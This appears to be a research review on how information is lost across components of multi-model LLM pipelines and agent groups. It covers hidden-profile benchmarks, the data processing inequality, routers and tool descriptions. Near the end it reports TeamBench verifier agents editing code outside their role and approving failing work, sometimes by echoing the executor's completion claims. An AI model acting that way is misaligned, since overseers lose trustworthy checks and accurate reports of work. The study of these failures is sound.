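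When compressors failed, 36.3% of the summaries contained a wrong answer, 33.3% contained no answer, and 30.4% left out necessary details. One question was where a patient's cancer had spread. Her records listed the brain, lungs, liver, heart, lymph nodes, muscles and bone. The summary named a tumor in the brain and one in the lymph nodes but reduced the rest to "multiple metastases", so the predictor could only answer that there were other, unspecified locations. Another question was about a heart procedure in 1995, which the records mentioned only under "Other Diagnoses". The summary described the patient's urinary infection in 2020 instead.

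A larger compressor improved accuracy more than a larger predictor did. On the patient records, replacing a 1.5-billion-parameter compressor with a 7-billion-parameter one made the answers 1.6 times as accurate, while increasing the predictor from 70 to 405 billion parameters improved accuracy by at most 12%. The comparison favors compressors somewhat, because it starts from a very weak compressor and an already capable predictor. Most of the models also answered without the extended reasoning that is now common.

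Even when a passage reaches the generator, it may have no effect on the answer. Chen and colleagues gave the whole text to Gemma 3, an open model from 2025, so that the evidence was always in the prompt. It answered 22.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 95.1% when they gave it only the evidence. The model could use the evidence, but usually failed to when the rest of the book was included. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, review earlier research with similar results. In one older test, eleven of thirteen models scored less than half as well with 32,000 tokens of text as with a short text. They add that the decline varies between models and tasks, so newer models may do considerably better than Gemma 3 did here.

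A model can also find the right answer and then leave it out of its final answer. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, looked at 124 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly in a single run but incorrectly when the work was split into a chain of steps. For 23 of them, the right answer appeared in the chain's reasoning but not in its final answer.

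The generator may instead answer from its training. It produces each token from both its prompt and its trained parameters, so either can determine the answer when the two disagree. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments with outdated documents, roughly two-thirds of the answers stayed correct when the prompt did not tell the model to trust the document, which suggests that the models were following their training. Ignoring the document helped there because it was wrong. A generator that ignored a correction newer than its training would give the old dose. We cannot assume that this would happen equally often, since a model may be more likely to follow a current document than an obsolete one.

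Last, a verifier may detect the mistake without any effect on the answer. Sometimes this is a design flaw, because the program logs the verifier's objection but releases the draft anyway. The generator can also receive the objection and still not change its answer. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this under favorable conditions. One model had up to ten attempts at a problem, and a second model, which could see the correct answer, explained the first model's mistakes without revealing the answer.

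On AIME, a mathematics competition, the best models of early 2025 still finished 15–25% below the accuracy they would have reached by acting on all the feedback they received. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the gap was 3–8%. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options after learning they were wrong. Jiang and colleagues found that neither a model's confidence nor its familiarity with the subject explained this.

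Objections usually help a model fix its response. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), feedback raised the share of flawed responses fixed in realistic cases from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. A pipeline that uses a small model to revise its drafts could therefore leave nearly half of its verifier's valid objections unresolved.

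### What a later component cannot restore

Information theory sets a limit on what later components can recover. The **mutual information** I(X;Z) measures how much knowing Z reduces our uncertainty about X:

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X beforehand and H(X|Z) is what remains once we know Z. Suppose a doctor considers 5 mg and 10 mg equally likely to be the current dose. The doctor's uncertainty is one bit. Passages that settle the matter provide one bit of information, while passages that would have been the same either way provide none.

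The **data processing inequality** concerns information that passes through an intermediate stage. If Y depends on X only through Z, then

I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z).

In a pipeline, X could be the contents of the document store, Z the five passages in the prompt, and Y the answer. The proof takes one step. We can divide the information that Y and Z together give about X in two ways:

I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y).

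The second term on the left is the information the answer adds about the store once we know the passages. It is zero because the answer depends on the store only through those passages. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(X;Y) cannot exceed I(X;Z).

If the reranker in the dose example would have returned the same five passages whether or not the correction existed, the passages give no information about which dose is current. A generator or verifier that works only from those passages can do no better than guess.

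The condition that Y depends on X *only through Z* is strict, and a pipeline can escape it in two ways. If the generator can search the store again, information has a second route to the answer. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, separate the benefit of a new search from the benefit of more thought. They write the probability of a wrong decision as

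V(H) + e(H),

where H is all the information available so far, V(H) is the lowest probability of error that anyone could achieve with it, and e(H) is the additional error from using it badly. Reviewing a draft against the same passages can reduce only e(H). Reading another source can reduce V(H) as well.

The other way a correction can reach the final answer is through the generator's training, if the model learned the correction from a copy elsewhere and its instructions let it use what it learned. A correction published after training can't reach the answer this way.

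The inequality limits the information in the answer, but processing can still make answers more accurate. On the patient records, GPT-4o answered about four percentage points more accurately from the larger compressors' summaries than from the full records. A summary adds no information about the records, but it can put the information in a form that the predictor uses better, which is partly why He and colleagues chose summaries.

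They also estimated the mutual information between documents and summaries. For each summary z of a document x, they compared the probability of a model writing z from x with the average probability of writing it from any of the N documents in the test:

estimated I(X;Z) = average of log [ p(z|x) / average of p(z|x′) over all documents x′ ].

More informative summaries tended to accompany better predictions. On a collection of web pages, the estimate of how informative the summaries were had a correlation of −0.84 with a measure of how poorly a model predicted the correct answers.

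But the estimate measures how distinctly a summary identifies its document, which is not quite what a doctor needs. For N documents, it can never exceed log N, or about 4.3 bits for 20 documents. It approaches that limit when each summary is far more probable given its own document than given any other. A summary containing only a patient's name and date of birth could come close to the limit without mentioning a diagnosis. The estimate is therefore more useful for comparing compressors than for checking whether a particular fact survived.

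### One model or several

Several researchers have used the inequality to ask whether dividing a task among language models is worthwhile. Tran and Kiela compare a single model that has the full context C with a system whose final component sees only messages M written from C. The single model could write the same messages itself and answer from them, so its lowest achievable error cannot be higher than the divided system's. This argument assumes the single model makes perfect use of its context.

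They tested the prediction with four models on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Every system had the same limit on *thinking tokens*, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before its final answer. With a limit of 1,000, the single model averaged 41.8% correct, compared with 37.9% for a chain of models that passed messages forward and 38.8% for a debate. With a limit of 5,000, the single model averaged 42.7%, the debate 42.0% and the chain 38.6%. With a limit of 100, the single model did worst of the three.

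The experiment supports using one model rather than a chain on such questions, but gives little reason to prefer one model to a debate when the budget is large. Tran and Kiela also damaged the context to test what happens when the assumption of perfect context use fails. The single model still did better than the chain when they replaced 30% of the context's tokens with random ones, but the chain was clearly better when they replaced 70%.

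Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, derives a related result that when agents all receive the same evidence, their messages cannot contain any information about the answer that the evidence lacked. Such agents may still be useful, because a real model can benefit from more computation on the same evidence, and exchanging messages is one way to provide it. The practical question is whether exchanging messages works better than asking one model several times and taking the most common answer.

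In nine published studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons where a multi-agent system beat a single run of one model and where the study had also tested repeated runs. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared against the repeated runs. A fair comparison also has to account for communication between agents. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts every message roughly twice, because one agent writes it and another reads it.

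The result about shared evidence does not apply to the interaction example, where each component holds a different fact. In that case, a message can give the receiving component new information, but that component must still combine the facts correctly.

Anchan and Sen explain why some studies nevertheless find large gains from dividing a long task. As a single model works, its context grows and each step becomes less reliable. A fresh model starts with a short context but depends on the previous model's summary, which may omit something. Dividing the task helps once the loss of reliability from a long context outweighs the loss of information in the summary.

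They illustrate this with a model that reconciles a ledger one transaction at a time. They measure the loss at each step as the negative logarithm of its probability of success, so that losses add up over the task, and they assume a loss of 0.002 + 0.000005c when the context contains c tokens. The instructions take 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400, so a single model's loss at transaction t is

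0.002 + 0.000005 × (1,000 + 400t) = 0.007 + 0.002t.

If a fresh model handles each transaction, it needs 1,700 tokens, which cover the instructions, the new transaction and a 300-token summary. Its loss is 0.0105 for every transaction, plus 0.02 for the handover. From the 12th transaction on, the single model has a greater loss per transaction than the fresh model, and at the 22nd its total loss exceeds that of the divided system.

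These numbers are invented, but Anchan and Sen also ran a real ledger task. They measured how quickly one model deteriorated and how much each handover hurt performance, and predicted that models working in shifts of five transactions would start to outperform a single model at a depth of ten. The shifts did perform better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and their success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. The experiment covered one task and one model, with no runs near the predicted crossing point. Still, the results are good evidence that information gets lost both in a long context and at a handover, and that avoiding one loss can mean accepting the other.

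### Measuring the loss at each stage

The most direct way to measure a component's loss is to compare what enters it with what leaves it. For a reranker, *Re³Rank* (2026) uses *conditional recall*:

relevant passages in the reranker's top k / relevant passages it received.

This measure does not penalize the reranker for passages that the retriever never found.

Suppose an engineer tests a pipeline on 1,000 questions, each of which depends on a correction. The retriever finds the correction in 95% of runs, the reranker keeps it in 80% of those, and the generator uses it in 90% of those that remain. The correction reaches the answer in

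0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.684

of the runs, or about 68%, although every component succeeds at least 80% of the time. The retriever loses the correction in 50 runs, the reranker in 190 and the generator in 76. Multiplying the rates does not require the components' errors to be independent, because each rate already counts only the runs in which the correction survived the previous stage.

These counts also show that some repairs could achieve little. For example, a verifier given the same passages as the generator receives the correction in only 76 of the 316 unsuccessful runs. It cannot help with the other 240 unless it learned the correction in training.

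Another method is to replace one component with a perfect substitute and see how much the final result improves. In a test with known answers, the engineer can insert the correction into the reranker's output by hand. If the other rates stay the same, the results are as follows:

| Perfect component | Correction reaches the answer | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | – |
| Retriever | 72.0% | 3.6 |
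| Reranker | 85.5% | 17.1 |
| Generator | 76.0% | 7.6 |

A perfect reranker would keep the correction in 190 more runs, but the generator would fail to use it in a tenth of them, so the gain is 171 runs. This assumes that these 190 runs are no harder for the generator than the others. They may well be harder, since a confusingly worded correction could cause errors in both the reranker and the generator. Running the pipeline with the perfect reranker substituted for the real one tests this assumption.

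*MathConstruct* (2025), a benchmark of mathematical problems that require constructing an example, compared two kinds of feedback. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 60.5% of the problems with feedback only on the format of its answers. It solved 66.9% with feedback from the benchmark's own checkers, which could identify every mathematical mistake. A better verifier could therefore have added at most about six percentage points in this setup. Solving the remaining third of the problems would have required a better solver, or one that responded better to criticism.

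The results depend on exactly what the substitute does. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the full text and the evidence alone both count as perfect retention, but Gemma 3 did far better with the evidence alone. A reranker that kept all 50 passages would never lose the correction, but the generator might then use it in far fewer than 90% of runs.

An engineer can also remove a component or add one, and look at what happens case by case. Chen and colleagues define a *repair rate*, the share of earlier losses that a new arrangement saves, and a *breakage rate*, the share of earlier successes that it loses. If the original arrangement kept the evidence in a fraction r of cases, then

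change in r = (1 − r) × repair rate − r × breakage rate.

Suppose engineers add a new stage, with a repair rate of 50% and a breakage rate of 5%, in front of the reranker that keeps 80% of corrections. The share of corrections kept rises by 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.06, from 80% to 86%. The average doesn't show that 4% of all cases used to succeed and now fail. An engineer would want to look at those cases before releasing the new version.

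### Useful filtering and harmful loss

Every component in a pipeline discards information, and most of what it discards does no harm. Let A be the correct answer to the doctor's question, X the documents and Z the part of them that a component passes on. The component has removed nothing relevant if

I(A;Z) = I(A;X),

so that Z reveals as much about the answer as the full documents would. The evidence in Chen and colleagues' test made up less than 0.1% of the text. Someone who kept only that would discard nearly everything and lose nothing that mattered to the question.

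Real filters rarely meet this standard, but they can still be worth using. The small scoring model lost the evidence in 13.9% of cases, yet Gemma 3 answered 31.5% of the questions correctly from the filtered text, compared with 22.2% from the full text. Removing distracting sentences helped more often than losing evidence hurt. But when the evidence is gone, the passages in the prompt can no longer support the right answer, so the higher average doesn't help a doctor whose question is one of those cases.

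The same filter can also harm one generator but not another. Chen and colleagues added Provence, a model that prunes irrelevant sentences, after their scoring model. Accuracy hardly changed for Gemma 3 but fell from 26.6% to 21.8% for Llama 3.1, although both received the same text. Testing the filter by itself would not have revealed this difference.

How much a message leaves out is also a poor guide to its value. Ao and colleagues imagine a service center that can handle eleven of twelve appointments and needs an outside provider for the other. A specialist reads the list of providers for one appointment and may send a coordinator a one-word reply, reporting either whether one named provider is free or whether anyone on the list is. Both replies are equally short and accurate. If the named provider is free, the coordinator can complete the schedule immediately after the first reply. The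 second reply doesn't identify a provider, but from a "yes" the coordinator learns that opening the list will solve the problem.

Similarly, the reranker in the dose example could pass on, along with its five passages, a note that the store holds a newer document about the same drug. The note would omit the new dose, so it would help only if the generator could search. The generator would then have a reason to look for the correction before it answered.

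## Groups of models that fail to pool their information

If the components in the interaction example could message one another freely, each could send the others the fact it holds, and the warning would follow. Groups of people in this position often fail to share what they know, even when nobody has a reason to keep anything back. Psychologists study this problem with a **hidden profile**, a group task in which the facts everyone knows favor a wrong option. Members can identify the right option only by combining facts that each of them alone knows.

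### Hidden profiles in human groups

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), university students read about three invented candidates for student body president and then chose one in groups of four. Each candidate had 16 attributes, which a separate sample had rated as good, bad or neutral. Candidate A had the most good attributes, and 83% of the 18 groups whose members read all the information chose A.

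Other groups received the same attributes in pieces. The table shows how many each member read in one version of the experiment.

| Candidate | Good points in full profile | Good points each member read | Bad points in full profile | Bad points each member read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Each member had a different two of A's good points, so a thorough discussion would have recovered all eight. But in this version, support for B rose from 61% of participants before discussion to 75% afterwards. A second version split the initial support between B and C, in the hope that disagreement would draw out more information, but these groups did no better. Across both versions, only 18% of 38 groups chose A, although the instructions had warned participants that others might know things they did not.

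Part of the explanation is simple probability. Suppose each member who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, independently of the others. A private fact then comes up with probability p, but a fact known to all n members comes up with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each member independently has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a group of four has a 76% chance of hearing a fact that all of them know and a 30% chance of hearing one that only one of them knows. With eight members, the first chance rises to 94% and the second stays at 30%. Stasser and Titus add that people tend to argue for the option they already prefer, which makes them even less likely to mention a fact that counts against it.

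Lu, Yuan and McLeod reviewed 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that hidden-profile groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. Paying participants to find the best answer doesn't seem to solve the problem. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes did so, and gave every attribute a rating, yet groups found the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups focused on facts that all members had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected decision quality.

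### HiddenBench and the evacuation task

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles for language models. In one, four agents play the leaders of a village that has to evacuate. They can go to West City over a bridge, to East Town through a tunnel, or to North Hill by a driveway or walking trails.

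All four agents have the same seven facts. Three describe the routes. The others are that West City has hotels ready with supplies, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, that North Hill has only a school without privacy, and that a mudslide blocks the trails to North Hill. Each agent also has one private fact:

- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
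- A supply truck was heading to the tunnel.
- A massive fire blocks the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out West City, because the water will reach the bridge. The last two rule out East Town, because the fire must be on the tunnel route. That leaves North Hill, which cars can still reach by the driveway. The agents have distributed knowledge of the right answer from the start, just as the components in the interaction example have distributed knowledge of the warning. But an agent that knows about the fire without knowing the truck's route has no particular reason to think the fire matters, and the shared facts make North Hill look like the worst choice.

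The agents vote, exchange messages of one or two sentences over several rounds, and vote again. Nobody tells them that their information differs. Li and colleagues score a group by the share of its agents that choose correctly, and compare that score with the same model's score when it has every fact before any discussion.

The experiments covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, with ten sessions per task. Groups with divided information averaged 30.1% accuracy, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing among three options. Single agents with all the information averaged 80.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67.1% in groups and 98.1% with all the information, while GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well it did in a group.

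Li and colleagues also recruited 24 groups of four people for three tasks the researchers had designed by hand. Each group had 15 minutes to chat, and participants earned money for a correct answer.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed 54% of the gap between the first and last columns for people, and 31% for GPT-4.1. People were worse than GPT-4.1 at solving the tasks when they had all the facts, but better at getting the facts from one another. The comparison covers only one model and three tasks, so we can't infer from it how people would compare with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

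Models and people may fail for different reasons, even though their failures look similar. Stasser and Titus took back the candidate descriptions before the discussion, so their participants had to rely on memory. An agent in HiddenBench has its private fact in its prompt every time it speaks. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) also cautions against concluding that artificial agents share a human bias.

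### Failing to share or failing to combine

A group might miss the right answer because nobody mentions the private facts, or because nobody puts them together. To distinguish these causes, Li and colleagues made every agent include all its information in its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could evidently combine the facts once they had them, so the main problem was that they had not shared them. Adding an agent that summarized the discussion after each round helped less, raising accuracy to 24.1% for GPT-4.1 and 71.3% for Gemini, because a summary can include only what someone has already said.

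The GPT-4.1 result partly reflects how Li and colleagues made the benchmark. GPT-4.1 wrote 200 candidate tasks, and they kept the 57 on which it chose correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when the facts were divided and there had been no discussion. (They designed three of the other eight tasks and adapted five from studies of people.) Selecting tasks this way almost guaranteed GPT-4.1 a high score after full disclosure. Gemini 2.5 Flash was not used in the selection, so its 98.2% is better evidence.

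The 3.7% starting point is also unusually low. Li and colleagues' results for groups of three and four imply that GPT-4.1 averaged about 34% over the full benchmark, and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 55.0%. Forced disclosure would probably add less on a typical task than the rise to 92.6% suggests, whether the difference comes from the sample of 18 tasks or from the settings.

People respond to disclosure differently from language models. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave participants partial information about a hiring decision, then a record of a discussion that contained all the information. The participants still hardly ever found the right option. Language models may be better at abandoning a first impression, but the tasks also differ. In the evacuation task, the facts eliminate two options. A hiring decision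 requires weighing strengths against weaknesses, and no single fact proves the first choice wrong.

Asking agents to share information was less effective than making them share it. On the three hand-designed tasks, GPT-4.1 reached 36.7% accuracy when the prompt mentioned that agents had different information and 46.7% when it told them to share everything. Longer discussion didn't reliably help either, with accuracy at 10.8% after five rounds, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20. Instructing one of the four agents to disagree roughly doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy, to 49.2%, but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

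A more structured discussion worked for all three models that Li and colleagues tried. In each of two rounds, every agent states one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarizes the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes. GPT-4.1 reached 80.0% on the 18 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 74.3%.

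The agents must have been fairly good at choosing which facts to state. In the evacuation task, an agent has eight facts and can state at most four in two rounds. If each agent picked four at random, its private fact would come up half the time, and all four agents' private facts would come up in only one in 16 discussions. The request for a reason against the leading option probably helps, since most of the private facts are such reasons, and an agent that would otherwise agree with the majority has to look for one.

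Larger groups generally did worse, though the decline wasn't steady. Discussion improved GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three, 25 in groups of four, 6 in groups of five, 20 in groups of six and less than one in groups of seven. Each of the three largest group sizes had only five tasks. The tasks also get harder as groups grow, because the instructions for generating them require every agent to hold a fact that the answer depends on. If each private fact came up with probability 0.7, independently of the others, all of them would come up 34% of the time in a group of three and 8% in a group of seven. Accuracy would then fall even if agents shared facts just as readily in large groups as in small ones.

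### Evidence from other tasks

HiddenBench tested models of the 2025 generation, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on newer ones. Other experiments from 2026 mostly found the same failure, in which groups lose information before they can discuss it. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) uses the Wason task, a logic puzzle in which solvers choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. It counts a card as unique information if only one member chose it at the outset. Human groups almost always brought such cards up early, while groups of models often never mentioned them, apparently because a majority had quickly settled on another answer. Everyone could see the same cards, so these groups lost a minority opinion rather than a private fact.

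*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) describes this behavior with a withholding rate. Discussion helps less as the rate approaches a critical threshold, and above the threshold it doesn't help at all. How the task distributes information affects both the rate and the threshold, so a model that speaks up in one task may stay silent in another.

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, tested newer open models on artificial tasks with exact answers. In one task, the first agent knew an error code and the second had a manual listing whether each code called for service. The first agent only had to send the code. Two Qwen3.5 models answered all 100 cases correctly this way, but a small Gemma 4 model left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges. Like the groups in HiddenBench, the Gemma model failed to share needed information, even though the task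 seems to leave little doubt about what to send.

### When the designer decides what to pass on

An agent in a discussion has to judge which facts to mention. In a fixed pipeline, the developer decides this in advance by writing a program that copies each component's output into the next one's input. Forced disclosure in HiddenBench is a rule of this kind, so its success is encouraging for pipelines that can forward everything. But the evacuation task has only 11 facts, while a document store may hold thousands of passages.

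The developer also has to choose what form the components' reports take. Chu and Shen imagine an order for one of two equally common types of connector. One agent knows which type the customer ordered and another knows which type arrived. If we ask each for the probability that the two types match, each will correctly answer 50% whatever it has seen. Comparing the types would show whether they match, but combining the probabilities would not. In a fuller version with connectors, capacities and temperatures, a rule that forwarded the specifications gave 60 correct answers out of 60, while combining the agents' probabilities gave 44.

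Chu and Shen measure what the probabilities leave out as

I(Y; U | S, P),

the information that the agents' private observations U still provide about the outcome Y once we know the shared facts S and the reported probabilities P. In the simple connector case it is one bit, everything there was to know. In a further set of nine tests, this quantity closely predicted how much worse the larger Qwen model's predictions were when it pooled probabilities than when it read all the evidence.

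Probabilities are sufficient when the private observations are independent of one another, given the outcome and the shared facts. We can then multiply the agents' odds, after correcting for the shared information that each of them has already counted:

joint odds = O₁ × O₂ × … × Oₙ / Oₛⁿ⁻¹,

where Oₛ is the odds from the shared information alone. Suppose a machine is as likely as not to be faulty, and three sensors that are each right 70% of the time all report a fault. Each gives odds of 7 to 3, and together they give (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%.

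The interaction example violates this condition. If its eight worlds are equally likely, each component's fact leaves four possible worlds, one of which is dangerous, so each component would report a 25% risk. The average of the three reports is also 25%. The formula gives odds of (1/3)³ / (1/7)² = 49/27, or a probability of about 64%. Together, the three facts make the danger certain. A program that received only the risk scores could release the prescription even though every score was correct.

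The information a component should forward may also depend on a question it hasn't seen. In the manual task, with 64 tokens for messages, the Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly when the table holder first received the code, but only 74 when a fixed rule sent as much of the manual as would fit. Compressing the manual removed the advantage of receiving the code first for tables of up to 64 entries. With 1,024 entries, the compressed table fitted into 256 tokens, but the larger Qwen model read it correctly in only 22 of 25 cases. It got all 25 right after Chu and Shen allowed it eight times as many tokens for reasoning. Sending all the information therefore removes the need to choose what to forward, but can make the receiving component's task harder.

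A fixed pipeline can give repeated facts the same advantage that shared facts have in a discussion. Suppose four documents in the store repeat the old dose and one gives the correction, and each has a 30% chance of reaching the prompt. If those chances were independent, at least one copy of the old dose would reach the prompt 76% of the time and the correction 30%, the same figures as for shared and private facts in a group of four. Similar passages tend to get similar scores, so the real figures would differ, but repetition still gives the old dose more chances. Removing near-duplicates before reranking would reduce this advantage, but the filter would need to compare the doses, because the correction could also look like a duplicate.

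## Knowing which component knows: transactive memory, routers and orchestrators

The orchestrator in the interaction example consults the patient's record and the safety table, skips the product index, and reports no conflict. The index would have given it the right answer. The orchestrator went wrong because it lacked the information that the index is where to look up what brand A contains.

People in groups need facts of this kind too. In *Transactive Memory* (1987), the psychologist Daniel Wegner explained how couples and teams remember more than any one member could. Each member remembers some subjects and leaves the rest to others. They also keep a **directory** of who knows what, which they use to decide who should remember new information and whom to ask for it later. For example, someone whose partner handles the insurance can get a question about the policy answered without remembering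 anything in it. Wegner called this arrangement **transactive memory**.

Wegner, Erber and Raymond tested transactive memory theory in 1991 on 118 people who had been dating for at least three months. They paired some participants with their own partners and others with someone from another couple. Each pair studied material on subjects such as food and history without talking. The experimenters told some pairs which partner should remember which subjects, then tested each person alone. Real couples remembered more than strangers when they had no instructions, but less when they were told how to divide the subjects. The couples probably had a division of labor already, which helped them unless the experimenters imposed a different one.

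The components of a new pipeline are more like the strangers, because they have not worked together before and depend on a directory that someone gives them. A developer who adds fixed rules to a router that has already learned from experience may cause the same problem the couples had.

A directory in people's heads is hard to observe, so researchers usually look for signs of one. Kyle Lewis's 2003 questionnaire measures three: *specialization* (members know different things), *credibility* (they trust one another's knowledge) and *coordination* (they work together smoothly). Credibility is a doubtful sign in a pipeline, because a component that accepted everything it received would score highly.

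### Directories in a pipeline

Each part of the theory has a counterpart in a pipeline.

| Part of the theory | In a team | In a pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Specialization | Members remember different subjects | Components have different data, tools or training |
| Directory | Beliefs about who knows what | A router's scores, tool descriptions, an orchestrator's list of agents |
| Allocation | Telling the member who handles the subject | Writing new information to one component's store |
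| Retrieval | Asking that member | Calling a tool or agent and reading its reply |

A router's directory consists of numbers. For each request, the router computes a score for every component, often an estimate of the chance that the component will answer correctly, and sends the request to the component with the highest score. A tool's directory entry is a description written by the tool's developer. A language model reads it in its prompt when deciding whether to call the tool. An orchestrator's list of agents usually gives a name and a short description for each.

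The retriever's vectors help find passages within one store, as a library catalog helps find books. They are not a directory in this sense, because they do not indicate which of several components to query.

In the groups Wegner describes, every member has some idea of who knows what. In many pipelines, only the router or orchestrator has a directory of what each component knows, so one bad entry can prevent the whole system from using a component. The generator in the dose example has no directory and could not call another component even if it had one.

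Many pipelines also use their directories only for retrieval. New documents enter the store by a fixed route, and no step assigns them to a particular component. If the pipeline in the dose example had a component responsible for current doses, allocation would have sent the 2026 correction there, and that component could have marked the old guideline as outdated.

Suppose the orchestrator sends questions about ingredients to the index 60% of the time, and the index answers 98% of them correctly. If no other component can answer, the orchestrator gets the right ingredient in

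0.60 × 0.98 = 0.588

of cases, or about 59%. A perfect index would raise this only to 60%, while a perfect directory would raise it to 98%. An engineer who tested the index by itself would find hardly anything to fix.

### Missing, outdated and false entries

The simplest directory failure is a missing entry. The index might appear in the orchestrator's list with the description "finds products by name". That description is true, but it gives a language model little reason to call the index for a question about ingredients.

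An entry can also exist but use words that the searcher doesn't use. *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) describes this problem in companies, where teams that work apart develop different names for the same things, so a search fails even though someone has the answer. It proposes a protocol through which employees' AI assistants query one another's memories. In one test, a query about a "pharmaceutical compound registry" reached an invented colleague who kept the relevant notes under "drug-discovery", because a language model had earlier read the notes and written extra descriptions of their topics.

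Listing every tool also causes a problem, because each description takes up space in the prompt. Gan and Sun (2025), in *RAG-MCP*, compared giving a model the descriptions of all available tools with first searching for the relevant ones. Searching first raised the share of correct tool choices from 13.6% to 43.1%, but the model still chose wrongly more than half the time. The search can also leave out the right tool, in which case the model can't choose it for that request.

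An outdated entry was once correct. A hospital might move its product data to a new index while the old one stays on the orchestrator's list, still answering with last year's formulas. A router that learns from results should eventually notice, but this can take a long time. One common way to score a component is

successes / total tasks.

If a component has succeeded on 90 of 100 tasks and then breaks, its success rate is still 82% after ten failures in a row. A router choosing between it and an alternative with a 70% success rate would send the broken component 29 requests before switching. Counting only the last 20 tasks, of which 18 had succeeded before the break, would cut this to between five and seven, but a rate based on so few tasks also varies more by chance. In many pipelines, the router gets no feedback when an answer is wrong, so the rate may never fall.

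A false entry lists knowledge or skill that the component does not have. Suppose a general drug tool is described as "checks all interactions" but compares only the names of active compounds. When it is queried about brand A and the new drug, it finds no match and reports no interaction. The orchestrator then has no reason to call the index.

Tool descriptions easily influence which tools a language model uses. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), Faghih and colleagues had models choose between otherwise equivalent tools after editing some of the descriptions. With suitable edits, GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model used a tool more than ten times as often as one with the original description. A developer who wants more traffic therefore has an incentive to exaggerate in a tool's description.

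### TeamBench and the accuracy of role labels

An entry can be false without anyone exaggerating, because a role in a prompt describes what a component is supposed to do, which may differ from what it does. In *TeamBench*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how closely language models keep to their roles in software and data tasks. A planner reads the full requirements but cannot change any files. An executor changes files and runs commands but sees only a short brief. A verifier reads the requirements and the executor's evidence, and gives the final verdict.

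The researchers separated these roles with prompts alone in one arrangement and enforced them with operating system permissions in another. They found no significant difference in how many tasks the teams passed, but verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times with prompts alone and 72 times with permissions. An orchestrator that listed such a verifier as an independent check would often have been wrong. Permissions did not make every role label more accurate, since executors did the planner's job 416 times with permissions, compared with 261 times with prompts alone.

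The verifiers were also unreliable. When they gave a verdict on work that failed an automatic grader, they approved it 49.4% of the time. The rate ranged from 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77% for Gemini-3 Flash. Many runs ended without a verdict, and including those lowers the overall rate to 22.3%. Some verifiers repeated the executor's claim that the work was complete. In Lewis's terms, they had high trust in the executor, and that trust made the team perform worse. In a separate comparison on 155 tasks, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points.

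TeamBench also shows that a correct directory can achieve little. Each component's access is fixed, so the planner certainly has the requirements. Over 792 runs, Kim and colleagues found that the planner's messages contained an average of 79% of the critical terms from the requirements, but the executor's commands and their outputs contained only 24%. An executor can act on a requirement without repeating its wording, so some of the missing information may still have had an effect. Even so, much of the loss seems to have happened after the information reached the executor, the only component that could use it.

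Kim and colleagues compare this with research on transactive memory in newly formed teams. The comparison is plausible, but they did not test it, for instance by letting some teams work together for longer. Teams of people doing the same tasks had a similar problem. In 32 surveys from 11 sessions, participants named information missing across roles 14 times as a main reason for failure. They named only time pressure more often.

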